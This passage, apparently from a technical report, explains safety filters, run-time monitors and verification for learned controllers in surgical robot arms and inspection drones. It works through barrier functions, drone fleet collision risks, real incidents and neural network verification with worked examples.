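Capping the speed along each axis separately can change the direction in which the tool moves. If the policy commands 30 millimetres per second forwards and 10 sideways, and the software caps each at 20, the tool moves at 27 degrees from straight ahead instead of 18, which could matter beside an artery. Scaling both speeds by the same factor keeps the direction.

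Fixed limits also don't account for the situation. A speed of 20 millimetres per second is harmless 5 centimetres from the artery but dangerous 4 millimetres from it, so a cap low enough to be safe near the artery makes the arm too slow to be useful farther away.

With action masking, software removes forbidden options before the policy chooses. This works well when the policy picks from a short list, such as "slow down", "hold speed" and "speed up". A shield also uses a model of the machine to remove any action that might make a later violation unavoidable.

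The two inspection drones fly towards each other at 8 metres per second each, with one decision per second. If they hold speed at a gap of 40 metres, the gap after one second will be 24 metres. This is more than the required 21.2 metres, so the shield permits it. At a gap of 36 metres, holding speed would leave only 20 metres, so the shield removes both "hold speed" and "speed up".

When a policy outputs a continuous speed or acceleration, engineers need a way to find the nearest safe value, because there is no finite list of actions from which to remove the unsafe ones.

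### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(x) gives each state x of the machine a number. The states where h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set, and the number is zero at its edge. The filter permits an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is how fast h changes under that action and α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h after t seconds is at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt). That number shrinks but never becomes negative, so a machine that starts in the safe set stays there.

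At every control step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the action u that minimises |u − u_policy|² among all actions that meet the condition. If the policy's action u_policy already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

For the tissue arm, let h be the measured distance between tool and artery minus 3.5 millimetres, and suppose the arm accepts speed commands. If the artery is still, h falls at exactly the speed v at which the tool approaches it, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α at 2 per second:

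| Measured distance | h | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm/s |
| 8.5 mm | 5 mm | 10 mm/s |
| 5.5 mm | 2 mm | 4 mm/s |
| 3.5 mm | 0 mm | 0 mm/s |

Suppose that, at 5.5 millimetres from the artery, the policy commands 12 millimetres per second towards the artery and 9 along it. The nearest permitted action is 4 towards the artery and 9 along it, so the tool keeps working on the fold and only its approach slows down.

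The choice of α is a safety decision. With α at 20, the arm is still allowed to approach at full speed when h is 1 millimetre. If the arm takes 0.1 seconds to respond, it travels 2 millimetres in that time and ends up 1 millimetre past the edge, using half of the stopping distance built into the boundary.

A drone needs a longer condition because its motors control acceleration, and acceleration takes time to change the distance. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, works through the case of a drone and a round obstacle. Here h is the squared distance between their centres minus the squared clearance, and the filter requires

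h″ + (α₁ + α₂)h′ + α₁α₂h ≥ 0

where h′ and h″ are the first and second rates of change. Suppose a drone is 12 metres from the centre of a pylon, must stay 5 metres from it and approaches at 4 metres per second. With both constants at 1, h is 144 − 25 = 119, and the condition works out to braking at 1.7 metres per second squared or more.

In Rahmadiansah's simulations, the unfiltered drone cut more than 1.4 metres into the required clearance. With the filter, it came within 1 millimetre of the edge of that clearance but did not cross it. The clearance therefore has to include any allowance for wind or sensor error. The simulations included no wind or sensor error, and the obstacles did not move.

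### A surgical test and a drone test

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, applied a barrier filter to three kinds of surgical controller, including one trained by reinforcement learning with expert demonstrations. They first trained a network on 100 demonstrations per task to predict how the robot moves, then designed the filter to allow for that network's errors. A second barrier kept the robot close to the states in the demonstrations, where the predictions should be most accurate. The robot had to complete four simulated tasks while staying out of a cylindrical or spherical no-go zone in its way.

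The table shows their results for the policy trained by reinforcement learning, with the cylinder first and the sphere second. Runs without the filter could count as successes even if they involved collisions, while runs with the filter had to be collision-free.

| Task | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Success, no filter | Success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a needle | 50% / 70% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
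| Retrieve gauze | 72% / 50% | 0% / 0% | 72% / 74% | 68% / 82% |
| Pick up a needle | 98% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 94% / 94% | 87% / 62% |
| Transfer a block | 57% / 58% | 0% / 0% | 73% / 73% | 65% / 55% |

The filter prevented every collision and reduced performance moderately, though the robot failed far more often when picking up a needle near the sphere. The other controllers did worse. A policy trained by imitation still collided in up to 18% of filtered runs, and its success at picking up the needle fell from 99% to 12%. So a developer can't assume that a filter suited to one policy will suit another.

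Hu and colleagues also tested the policy trained by reinforcement learning on a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of the surgical robot. The robot entered the no-go zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none with it. Ten trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in five. The zones were fixed shapes whose positions the robot knew in advance, whereas a surgeon usually doesn't know exactly where an artery lies under fat.

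In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that uses a depth camera to fly a drone through dense obstacles. They ran 400 simulated flights at each speed, with and without a barrier filter. A flight succeeded if the drone reached the goal area, so failures include getting stuck as well as crashing.

| Target speed | Success, no filter | Success, filter | Average speed, no filter / filter |
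|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.75% | 3.03 / 3.00 m/s |
| 5 m/s | 94% | 100% | 4.99 / 4.90 m/s |
| 7 m/s | 52.25% | 75% | 6.99 / 6.79 m/s |
| 9 m/s | 37.25% | 47.5% | 8.70 / 9.00 m/s |

The filter corrected the policy's commands on about 13% of control steps, with almost no loss of speed. Each correction took less than 0.4 milliseconds to calculate. More than half the filtered flights at 9 metres per second failed, although the paper describes the filter as projecting the policy's commands onto a "provably safe set". The success rate at 5 metres per second was 100%, but it fell to 96.25% in a separate set of 160 flights.

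The same experiment tested a training penalty for unsafe approaches. The penalty raised the success rate from 67.75% to 94% at 5 metres per second but lowered it at 7 and 9, where a drone has too much momentum for the policy to learn the limit from penalties alone. Adding the filter to the policy trained with this penalty raised the success rate at every speed, most at 7 metres per second. The experiment didn't test the filter without the penalty.

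It also matters whether the filter is added during or after training. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), adding a filter only after training could make a drone stop partway through a maze, and fewer drones arrived overall. A policy trained with the filter flew the route, but when the experimenters switched the filter off, it entered a turn too fast and hit the wall because the filter had always done the braking. Training a policy with the filter therefore improves performance but increases dependence on the filter working.

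### Handing over to a backup controller

A filter corrects the policy's action. In run-time assurance, a monitor can take control away from the policy altogether and give it to a simpler controller. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out this architecture for drones. The policy is the "complex function", which developers don't have to build to aviation standards. Four other parts have to meet whatever assurance level the safety assessment gives them:

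- **Input manager:** checks sensor data for impossible or inconsistent values before the other parts use it.
- **Safety monitor:** watches the policy's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both.
- **Switch:** passes on commands from exactly one source at a time.
- **Recovery function:** the backup controller, which keeps the aircraft safe and returns control to the policy if possible.

The designer sets two limits. Crossing the outer limit means the whole system has failed. Crossing the inner limit makes the monitor switch to the backup, and the gap between the two limits must be large enough for the backup to work. For the inspection drones, the outer limit is 2 metres between their nearest edges. The inner limit is 24.7 metres between their centres, which allows for position error, reaction time and braking. The backup might brake and hover, then move aside if the other drone keeps coming.

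The designer must also calculate the system's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which a monitor can detect the danger and a backup can deal with it. Suppose the monitor detects only drones that broadcast their position, and the backup can hold the aircraft in place only in wind below 8 metres per second. The system then covers only encounters with broadcasting drones in wind below that speed. ASTM forbids use of the system outside its coverage.

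The standard's first example is a system that prevents US Air Force F-16s from crashing into the ground, with the pilot as the unassured function. The system lets the pilot fly until impact is imminent, then pulls the aircraft up and hands control back. As with a learned policy, engineers can't trace the pilot's decisions to written requirements, and the system doesn't require them to.

For the same reason, most of the safety assurance can rest on a small monitor. The drone monitor compares a measured distance with a threshold, so a tester can check it by placing the drones at 24.6 metres and then at 24.8. Rahmadiansah's proof does not depend on the source of the drone's original command, so a company can retrain its policy without redoing the proof. ASTM lists easier upgrades after certification among the benefits of this approach.

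A more reliable monitor and backup also make the policy's own target easier to test. If their failure rate drops from one in 100 encounters to one in 1,000, the policy's allowed failure rate rises from one in 2,000 to one in 200, provided the failures are independent.

The monitor can't make up for a bad policy, though, and the standard advises designers not to use it that way. If the policy gets one encounter in ten wrong and the drones have two encounters per flight hour, they need the backup every five hours. If the backup fails once in 100 uses, they collide every 500 flight hours, while the budget allows one collision every 100,000 flight hours.

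Regulators may also want more evidence about the policy than this division of labour suggests, given EASA's position on small learned components. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues have described the reasoning behind a revision of F3269. One of them works for the FAA, but that doesn't make the standard an accepted means of compliance.

### When the model is wrong

A proof about a barrier function applies only to the equations it uses. The arm's calculation assumed that the artery was still. If breathing moves the artery towards the tool at 5 millimetres per second, h falls by an extra 5 millimetres per second, and the condition becomes v ≤ αh − 5. At a measured distance of 5.5 millimetres, the correct command is to back away at 1 millimetre per second, but the original filter permits an approach at 4. When h reaches zero, the original filter stops the tool, but the artery can still move into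 it.

The drones have the same problem if a heavy payload reduces their braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared. Each then needs 10.7 metres instead of 8 to stop from 8 metres per second. Together they use 5.3 metres more than planned, which exceeds the 2 metres that should remain between them.

Hu and colleagues tried to allow for errors of this kind, and under their theorem a robot that starts safe stays safe. Collisions still occurred in their simulations, so the theorem's assumptions didn't always hold. They based the error allowance on the largest errors they had measured, but later errors can be larger. Keeping the robot near its demonstrations makes larger errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

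A barrier also covers only the quantity in its equation. The arm's force limit would need a separate barrier, which requires a model of how tissue stretches. Such a model is much less certain than a model of how a robot moves.

### When the sensors are wrong

In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a real drone with a barrier filter flew three times among nine obstacles without a collision. A motion capture system in the room gave the drone its position 240 times a second. Outdoors, satellite navigation can be wrong by tens of metres near tall buildings, and an error that large would make the inspection drones' 24.7-metre limit meaningless.

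In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated delivery traffic with about 65 drones per episode. A learned policy adjusted each drone's speed to keep the drones at least 100 metres apart. They corrupted the position data by up to 60 metres and the speed data by up to 2 metres per second, using the most misleading errors within those limits, and compared two remedies. Both calculated the worst traffic situation consistent with the corrupted data. The first used a barrier filter to override actions that appeared unsafe in that situation. The second gave that situation to the policy as input and used the action it produced.

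The barrier filter made no measurable difference, but showing the policy the worst case cut near misses from an average of 0.24 per episode to 0.02. Zongo and Wei explain that the filter looks only one second ahead, so its overrides interrupt manoeuvres the policy has learned, which take many seconds.

They still see a reason to prefer the filter where a regulator demands proof, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the policy. Their own results weaken that argument, since near misses were as common with the filter as without it, even though it almost always found an action that met its condition. One likely reason is that the filter predicts the effect of the drone's own speed change but assumes the other drone keeps its speed. The other drone is running the same policy, so it may also change speed.

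When navigation was accurate, the better remedy raised near misses from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode because the policy reacted to dangers that weren't there. It also leaves the safety argument dependent on the policy, which the company wanted to avoid. The result probably reflects this filter more than barrier filters in general, because the filter had only three actions to choose from and the policy had never trained with it.

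### When the motors are too weak

Rahmadiansah's proof holds only if a permitted action exists at every moment. In the pylon example, a drone approaching at 4 metres per second had to brake at 1.7 metres per second squared. At 6 metres per second, the same condition requires just over 4 metres per second squared, which is more than the inspection drones can deliver. The drone could still stop in 4.5 metres and has 7, so a crash isn't inevitable. But no action it can take satisfies the filter's condition, so the guarantee no longer applies. The company has to specify what the drone does then, such as braking as hard as it can.

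Sometimes no action can prevent a collision. A drone at 8 metres per second that first sees a wall 5 metres ahead needs 8 metres to brake. The only remedy is to fly more slowly beforehand. With a 0.2-second reaction time and 5 metres of visibility, the limit is about 5.5 metres per second. Momentum probably explains many of the failures at 9 metres per second in the depth-camera experiment. The camera's field of view also limits safety. With moving obstacles, the filtered drone succeeded in 64% of simulated flights, and it failed mostly when something approached from a blind spot.

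### Needless interventions

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer dangers but intervenes more often when nothing is wrong. At Zongo and Wei's most cautious setting, the barrier filter overrode the policy in up to 100% of decisions when navigation was nearly perfect, without improving safety.

Even a low false-alarm rate causes frequent interruptions when a monitor makes many checks. If the arm's monitor checks the tissue 100 times a second for half an hour, it makes 180,000 checks. At one false alarm per 100,000 checks, it would interrupt retraction an average of 1.8 times per operation. Surgeons would soon stop using the monitor or stop taking its alarms seriously.

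ASTM recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate and preventing rapid switching between the policy and the monitor. For example, the monitor might return control at 24.8 metres, the policy might speed up, and the monitor might take over again at 24.7 metres. The company can prevent this by returning control only after the drones have passed each other.

### When stopping is unsafe

The case for a simple backup is strongest when one response is safe in every situation. A multirotor drone with enough battery can usually hover. A fixed-wing drone can't, but it can often circle. The arm holding tissue beside an artery has no such default:

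| Backup action | When it helps | When it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the arm | The tissue is still and under little tension | Breathing pulls the tissue against the locked gripper |
| Keep the force constant | The force is safe and the sensor works | The force reading is what failed |
| Ease the tension slowly | The surgeon isn't cutting | The fold sags into the path of the scissors |
| Open the gripper | The gripper is about to tear something | The gripper was pressing a bleeding vessel closed |

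F3269 allows several recovery functions with a rule for choosing among them, such as picking the one with the lowest risk. For the arm, the choice would depend on whether the surgeon is cutting, what the gripper is holding and which sensor has failed. Determining this from camera images would probably require another learned component, and the monitor would then no longer be small or provable.

The company could instead restrict the arm to situations where one backup is always tolerable. It might let the policy take over only when the gripper holds fat at least 10 millimetres from the artery and the pull is low enough to ease over two seconds without harm. A signal from the surgeon's console could delay the easing until the scissors are open and still, provided the pull stays below its limit in the meantime. The arm would be less useful, since surgeons most want help when the tissue is tight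 and the artery is close. For those cases the company would need direct evidence about the policy, because no simple backup can take over safely.

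## Several drones that coordinate with each other

When several drones run learned policies, each one's next move depends partly on what the others do, so adding drones changes the conditions the policy operates in. If the inspection company expands from two drones to 20 and installs the same policy on all of them, the policy will run in conditions that differ from those in which the company tested it.

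### Trained together, flown separately

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several policies learn at the same time in one simulator. Developers usually train them centrally and run them locally. During training, the critic can use the simulated positions of all the drones to estimate future reward. The actor gets only what a single drone could sense or receive by radio, because that is all it will have in flight. Often all the drones share one actor network, so developers can add drones to the fleet by copying the network to them.

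In *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, So and colleagues (2026) trained a shared policy for small drones that carry a load together on cables. Each training episode had a random number of drones, from three to five. Each drone received data about its own motion, the load, nearby obstacles and any neighbours within 25 centimetres. Training took about 12 hours on one workstation.

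While the drones are learning, each one's surroundings keep changing because the other drones' policies change. A manoeuvre that worked with last week's version of those policies may fail with today's. Freezing the policy solves this only if the whole fleet runs the same version. If a company updates 10 of its 20 drones, old and new versions will meet in the air, and tests in which all the drones run the same version don't cover those encounters.

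### Counting pairs

A fleet of n drones contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 drones form 6 pairs and 20 drones form 190. If each pair collides on average at most once per million hours of flying at the same time, a fleet of 20 has at most 190 collisions per million hours, or about one every 5,300 hours. This bound holds even if the collisions aren't independent, because average rates still add. It is pessimistic if many pairs never come near each other.

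Each of the 20 drones belongs to 19 pairs, so it could be in up to 19 collisions per million hours. The company's budget was one per 100,000 hours, or 10 per million. At this pair rate, the fleet can have at most 11 drones and stay within the budget. The proposed US permit would allow a delivery company at most 100 active drones. That many drones form 4,950 pairs, and the bound is one collision every 202 hours.

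The company also has to show that the pair rate stays the same when other drones are nearby, which it can't do with a test of only two drones.

### When a third aircraft arrives

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three simulated air taxis. From their starting positions, any two could have avoided each other, but when all three flew together, they came closer than the required separation even though all were trying to keep clear. Turning away from one aircraft can mean turning towards another, and by the time the conflict is visible, there may be no manoeuvre that keeps the required distance from both.

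Control engineers call such a starting position a "leaky corner". Finding all of them requires analysing the drones jointly, and that calculation quickly becomes too large. Choi, Aloor and colleagues instead tried to keep drones out of crowded situations. They calculated the distance beyond which a drone can stay clear of another whatever the other does. For their small drones this was 1 metre, twice the required separation of 0.5 metres. During training, a drone lost reward if more than one other drone was inside that distance and approaching. There was no penalty for a single approaching drone, because a barrier filter can handle one. In flight, the filter acts only on the most urgent neighbour.

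### Tests with more drones than in training

They compared this layered method in simulation with DG-PPO, which learns its own barrier function along with the policy, and the exponential barrier filter, which uses a hand-designed one. All three methods were trained with four drones. The table gives the near-collision rate, which is the share of recorded moments when two drones were closer than the required separation.

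| Method | 4 drones, random layout | 8 drones, two facing lines |
|---|---|---|
| DG-PPO | 0.04% | 9.1% |
| Exponential barrier filter | 0% | 8.8% |
| Layered method | 0% | 0% |

A developer who had tested only four drones would have seen almost no difference between the methods. But the eight-drone test also changed the layout and put twice as many drones in the same area, so the increase may come more from crowding than from fleet size. Each test consisted of 25 episodes, too few to rule out trouble in one flight out of ten. Choi, Aloor and colleagues write that their method "guarantees 100% safety" with more drones, but acknowledge that their formal guarantee covers only pairs of drones.

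The tests on real drones used only three, flying at no more than 1 metre per second. A motion capture system supplied their positions, and a single laptop ran all three policies. With the layered method, the drones passed through two shared waypoints and reached their landing spots in 13 seconds. With a policy trained without the filter but flown with it, they took 25 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a busy waypoint and that drone had to come round again.

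The load-carrying drones also used DG-PPO. Choi, So and colleagues report that it still outperformed other training methods when they increased the number of simulated drones from five to six and eight. Because the method worked with a larger fleet in one task but failed in another, the company would need evidence about its own policy on its own routes.

In real flights, teams of three to six drones carried loads together. The largest team had one more drone than any team in training. The teams completed every run except one, in which six drones stalled half a metre from the goal. In another flight, a team of five and a team of three avoided each other. These results are encouraging, but a central computer estimated the positions and gave each policy its local view, so the flights didn't test whether the drones could sense each other on their own.

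The safety proof for these drones also requires the developer to widen each distance limit by the largest error a drone makes in following its commands. The flights probably didn't meet this condition. The simulated drones had to keep their centres at least 18 centimetres apart, and the real ones flew in formation 20 centimetres apart. Average tracking errors were mostly between 3 and 5 centimetres, more than the 2-centimetre margin.

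### Late messages and wrong positions

In simulation, 76.2% of the drones in five-drone teams stayed within every limit for a whole run when all messages arrived. This fell to 72.4% when 2% of messages were lost at random, and to 61.4% when 5% were lost. Many violations were not collisions, because the limits include one on how far a drone may drift from its place above the load. Random message loss is a mild test, since radio interference can cut off communication across a whole fleet for seconds.

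A late message can be worse than a missing one if the receiver treats it as current. At 8 metres per second, a position report that is half a second old places an approaching drone 4 metres further away than it is. The inspection drones' 24.7-metre limit allows for only 2 metres of position error in total. The company could timestamp each message and have the receiver add the distance the sender may have covered since then, which would be 8 metres after one second without a new message.

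The effect of a position error depends on whether all the drones share it. If satellite navigation shifts every drone 5 metres east, the distances between them stay correct, but the whole fleet is 5 metres closer to any obstacle to the east. If the error affects only some of the drones, the distances between them are wrong too.

Both kinds of error occurred at a light show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes 500 drones of about one kilogram each on preset flight paths. Soon after take-off, some of them collided and fell, and one hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The investigators' account does not involve learned control.

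WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) reports the final findings. The pilot had placed the centre of the show about 5 metres from its correct position, and the heading was wrong by about 7 degrees. A 7-degree rotation moves a drone that is 150 metres from the centre by about 18 metres, which is how far the show had shifted towards the spectators. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The operator had no formal process for a second person to check these settings.

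The show had a geofence, a boundary that drones must not cross, but the fence rotated with the flight paths and ended up too close to the audience. Its buffer was also 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre, because the pilot's laptop still had an old setting. A fence that takes its coordinates from the same file as the flight paths can't catch an error in that file. The inspection company should therefore survey its boundary separately and have the drones compare it with the file before take-off.

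### When only one drone brakes

The inspection drones' 21.2-metre gap is large enough only if both drones brake. If one has lost its radio link or belongs to somebody else, it may fly straight on at 8 metres per second. The other needs 2.2 seconds and 9.6 metres to react and stop. In that time the first would cover 17.6 metres, so together they would need 27.2 metres, which is more than the gap. They would collide about 1.6 seconds after the braking drone detected the danger, at a closing speed of 10.6 metres per second.

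Moving sideways works better. If the drone keeps its forward speed and, after the same 0.2-second delay, accelerates sideways at 4 metres per second squared, it passes the other with about 1.3 metres between their nearest edges. To keep the full 2 metres, it must react when the gap is 23.4 metres. This raises the limit between the drones' centres, which includes the allowances for width and position error, from 24.7 to 26.9 metres. A tester can measure this with one real drone and one simulated intruder.

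The calculation fails if the intruder swerves to the same side as the drone. Choi, Aloor and colleagues describe two filters for this problem. With the cooperative filter, both drones solve the same equation for the pair, and each carries out its own half of the answer. This needs little room, but both drones must use the same data, and after a late message they would be solving different equations. The non-cooperative filter needs no agreement because it finds an action that is safe against the worst move the other aircraft could make, but it requires much more distance.

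Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026) point out in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* that a robot planning for the worst behaviour of every neighbour may freeze because it finds no forward motion safe.

### Filters that bring everyone to a stop

Suppose both inspection drones brake correctly and stop 2 metres apart, facing each other. Each policy still commands forward flight, but the closest action its barrier filter permits is to stay in place. The drones therefore remain stuck indefinitely, even though both filters are working as designed.

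This is a deadlock, which *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) defines as a state in which every robot has stopped, no controller commands any acceleration, and no robot has cleared the conflict zone. In a livelock, the robots keep adjusting without making progress, like two people in a corridor who repeatedly step to the same side. A warehouse robot can wait for help, but a hovering drone drains its battery and eventually has to land on whatever is below. Deadlock is therefore a hazard for the inspection company and needs its own requirement, such as a maximum time without progress.

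Drones usually settle who goes first with a priority rule, such as keeping to the right, going in order of arrival or bidding for the right of way. According to *LiveNet* (2024), such rules often falter when other robots are unpredictable and may not cooperate.

Rostomyan and colleagues build a preference into the filter instead of a fixed order. A central controller chooses the accelerations u₁ and u₂ of two robots, and part of what it minimises is

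u_min × (q₁₂ − q₂₁) × (u₁ − u₂)

where u_min is the strongest braking, a negative number, and the q values are settings. If q₁₂ is smaller than q₂₁, the expression is lowest when u₁ is below u₂, so robot 1 tends to give way. The barrier then lets only one robot at a time into a zone around the crossing, with a radius equal to the stopping distance plus a margin. They prove that deadlock can't occur under stated conditions. So far the method has run only in simulation, with ground robots on straight corridors, and it depends on a central computer that knows where every robot is.

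Sinhmar and colleagues do without the central computer and without messages. Each robot has a decision value z, and speeds up when z is positive and slows down when it is negative. The value follows

τ × dz/dt = −ρz + tanh(u × h)

Here h combines how urgent the conflict is with who would arrive first, u is the weight given to that evidence, and τ and ρ are constants. As z moves away from zero, u grows, so in an urgent conflict a tiny difference in arrival time grows until one robot goes ahead and the other drops back. The researchers proved this for any finite number of robots, given sufficient sensing range and motor power, and tested it on hardware.

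However, the method changes only speed. For two paths that cross at an angle α, the contested stretch extends d/sin α on either side of the crossing, where d is the required distance between the drones' centres. If d is 3.5 metres, this is 3.5 metres at a right angle and about 20 metres at 170 degrees. For a head-on meeting it is infinite, so no change of speed lets the drones pass each other on the same line. The inspection drones meet head-on, so they need new paths. The simplest solution may be to give each direction along the power line its own height.

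### One flaw in every aircraft

Suppose each of the 20 drones has a one in 10,000 chance per hour of crashing. If the causes are unrelated, two particular drones will both crash in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If the cause is a software fault that all the drones share and heavy rain triggers, all 20 may crash in one shower. The average number of crashes could be the same in both cases, but the second is much worse for the people underneath.

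Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed during tests in Oregon in December 2024. According to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025), their laser sensors misread rain as the ground, and the drones shut down their propellers more than 60 metres up. A software update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain. A learned policy can fail in the same way. Thousands of flight hours in dry weather would not have revealed the fault, however many drones had flown them.

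Drones in a fleet can also all lack the same information. On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane near Tolleson, Arizona. According to the NTSB's factual record, reproduced by the independent search site NTSB Reports (2025), a ground crew scanned the area for obstacles at about 06:58. Workers raised the crane between 07:30 and 08:00, and its tip reached roughly the height of the drones' planned route, about 60 metres. The first drone struck it at 09:49 and the second at about 09:58. Nobody was hurt. The record includes no probable cause and doesn't establish whether any part of the control software was learned.

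For fleet safety, the nine minutes between the collisions matter more than the failure to detect the crane. The first drone reached the crane less than two minutes after leaving the delivery centre. If the second flew a similar route, it took off several minutes after the first had crashed. The operator could have kept it on the ground with a simple rule that when a drone stops reporting without explanation, no other drone enters that area until someone has found out why.

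Stopping drones already in the air is harder. In Orlando, the pilot let the remaining drones finish the show after the collisions because pausing and recovering them in mid-air seemed more dangerous, and they landed without further incident. The inspection company needs a stopping procedure that it has tested with all 20 drones flying, because if they all head home at once, they will cross paths in ways that their normal routes avoid.

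### What traffic management can take over

Traffic management works on two time scales. Strategic deconfliction separates flights in advance by route, height or time, while tactical deconfliction keeps apart aircraft that are about to meet. A traffic management service for drones can do much of the strategic part because it has access to the flight plans of several operators, which no single drone has.

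This can make the learned policy's task much easier. If a service prevents 95% of the meetings between the two inspection drones, they still meet once every ten flight hours, and the policy can be allowed to fail in one encounter in 100 instead of one in 2,000. But the remaining meetings happen after the plan has already failed, and the policy probably fails more often in those conditions, so the company has to measure its failure rate in them.

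A service can also keep three aircraft from meeting at once. Choi, Aloor and colleagues explain that the collision avoidance systems on airliners assume a conflict involves only two aircraft. Advance planning usually makes this true, but it is harder to guarantee in dense drone traffic.

The service can't handle collision avoidance in the last seconds, because a drone that is 1.6 seconds from a collision can't wait for a server to reply. It also can't route drones around a crane that nobody has reported, or detect that an operator has entered the wrong coordinates if its own data come from that operator.

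Each aircraft also needs a way to stay safe when the service fails. Choi, Aloor and colleagues simulated air taxis at peak traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area, with every aircraft deciding for itself. Where eight routes merged into one, aircraft trained with the layered method were closer than the required 1,500 feet in 0.021% of recorded moments. Where two routes crossed, with 16 aircraft, they were too close in 0.056% of moments. Leaving the crowding penalty out of training raised that rate to 0.129%, more than twice the 0.058% for a policy trained without either the penalty or the filter. Air taxis can't stop in mid-air, so these figures don't transfer directly to the inspection drones, which could hover or land if they lost contact with the service. The company would still have to reserve enough height, battery and landing places for all 20 drones to do so at the same time.

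## Proving properties of the trained policy and searching for its failures

Even with filters, backups and traffic services, the policy still handles most encounters itself, so the inspection company needs to know how the policy behaves in untested situations. A frozen policy is a fixed mathematical function, so software can sometimes prove that a statement holds for every input in a region. When a proof isn't feasible, engineers can use a program to search a simulator for failures.

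### Bounding the output of a small network

A proof about a network f has the form

for every input x in region X, the output f(x) lies in the permitted set Y

For the drones, X might contain every reading with a gap of 10 to 26.9 metres and a closing speed of 5 to 16 metres per second, and Y might contain every output that doesn't speed the drone up. A verification tool looks for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If the tool finds one, engineers can replay it. The property holds if the tool shows that no counterexample exists. The tool may also run out of time before doing either.

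The simplest tools work out the range of each unit in the network, layer by layer. Take a toy controller for the tissue arm with two inputs, the pull p in newtons and the distance d in millimetres that the gripper still has to move:

h₁ = max(0, p + d)
h₂ = max(0, p − d)
speed = h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, ·) is called a ReLU, and many policy networks consist of layers of such units. Suppose p lies between 1 and 2, d lies between 0 and 1, and the speed must not exceed 2.5 millimetres per second. Then h₁ lies between 1 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so the speed lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3. Because the upper bound of 3 exceeds 2.5, it does not prove that the speed stays within the limit.

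The property is true, though. In this region p is never smaller than d, so the speed is (p + d) − (p − d) = 2d, which is at most 2. The bound of 3 combines a pull of 2 newtons in the first unit with a pull of 1 newton in the second, but the pull can't have both values at once. Interval bounds keep the range of each unit but lose the relationship between units. In a deeper network, later layers start from ranges that are already too wide, so the error usually grows.

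Splitting the region, with p between 1 and 1.5 in one half and between 1.5 and 2 in the other, lowers the upper bound on the speed to 2.5 in both halves, which proves the property. But the delivery vehicle's policy has 48 inputs, and halving the range of each one once would create about 281 trillion boxes. Better tools pass linear formulas through the network instead of plain ranges, which preserves much of the connection between units. They split a region only where the bounds are still too loose.

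### Exact solvers and ACAS Xu

A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once a solver fixes which of the two each unit does, the network reduces to linear equations that standard optimisation software can handle. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ cases to consider. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network.

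The solver avoids checking most of the cases. It starts with values that may break the rule connecting a unit's input to its output, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. After splitting about a tenth of the units, it could often work out the rest without splitting them.

The test case was an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Its designers had calculated a table of turning advice for each situation by optimising a reward, as in reinforcement learning, but without trial and error. Researchers then compressed the table from more than 2 gigabytes into 45 networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn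 is necessary.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved for 42 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in two kinds of situation where the other aircraft is directly ahead. This took about 11 hours of computing. Checking another property took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the remaining four. For one network, they found an input where the advice disagreed with the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

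One property failed on 35 networks, and the developers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The property hadn't accounted for the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice. The developers' decision may well be right, but an assessor should ask for written reasons whenever a developer drops a requirement because the policy failed it.

### What the tools can handle now

These questions have since become routine. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools each answered all 186 standard questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The property being checked held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The table shows the best result on several kinds of problem.

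| Problem | Numbers going in | Questions answered by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 6 | 80 of 80 |
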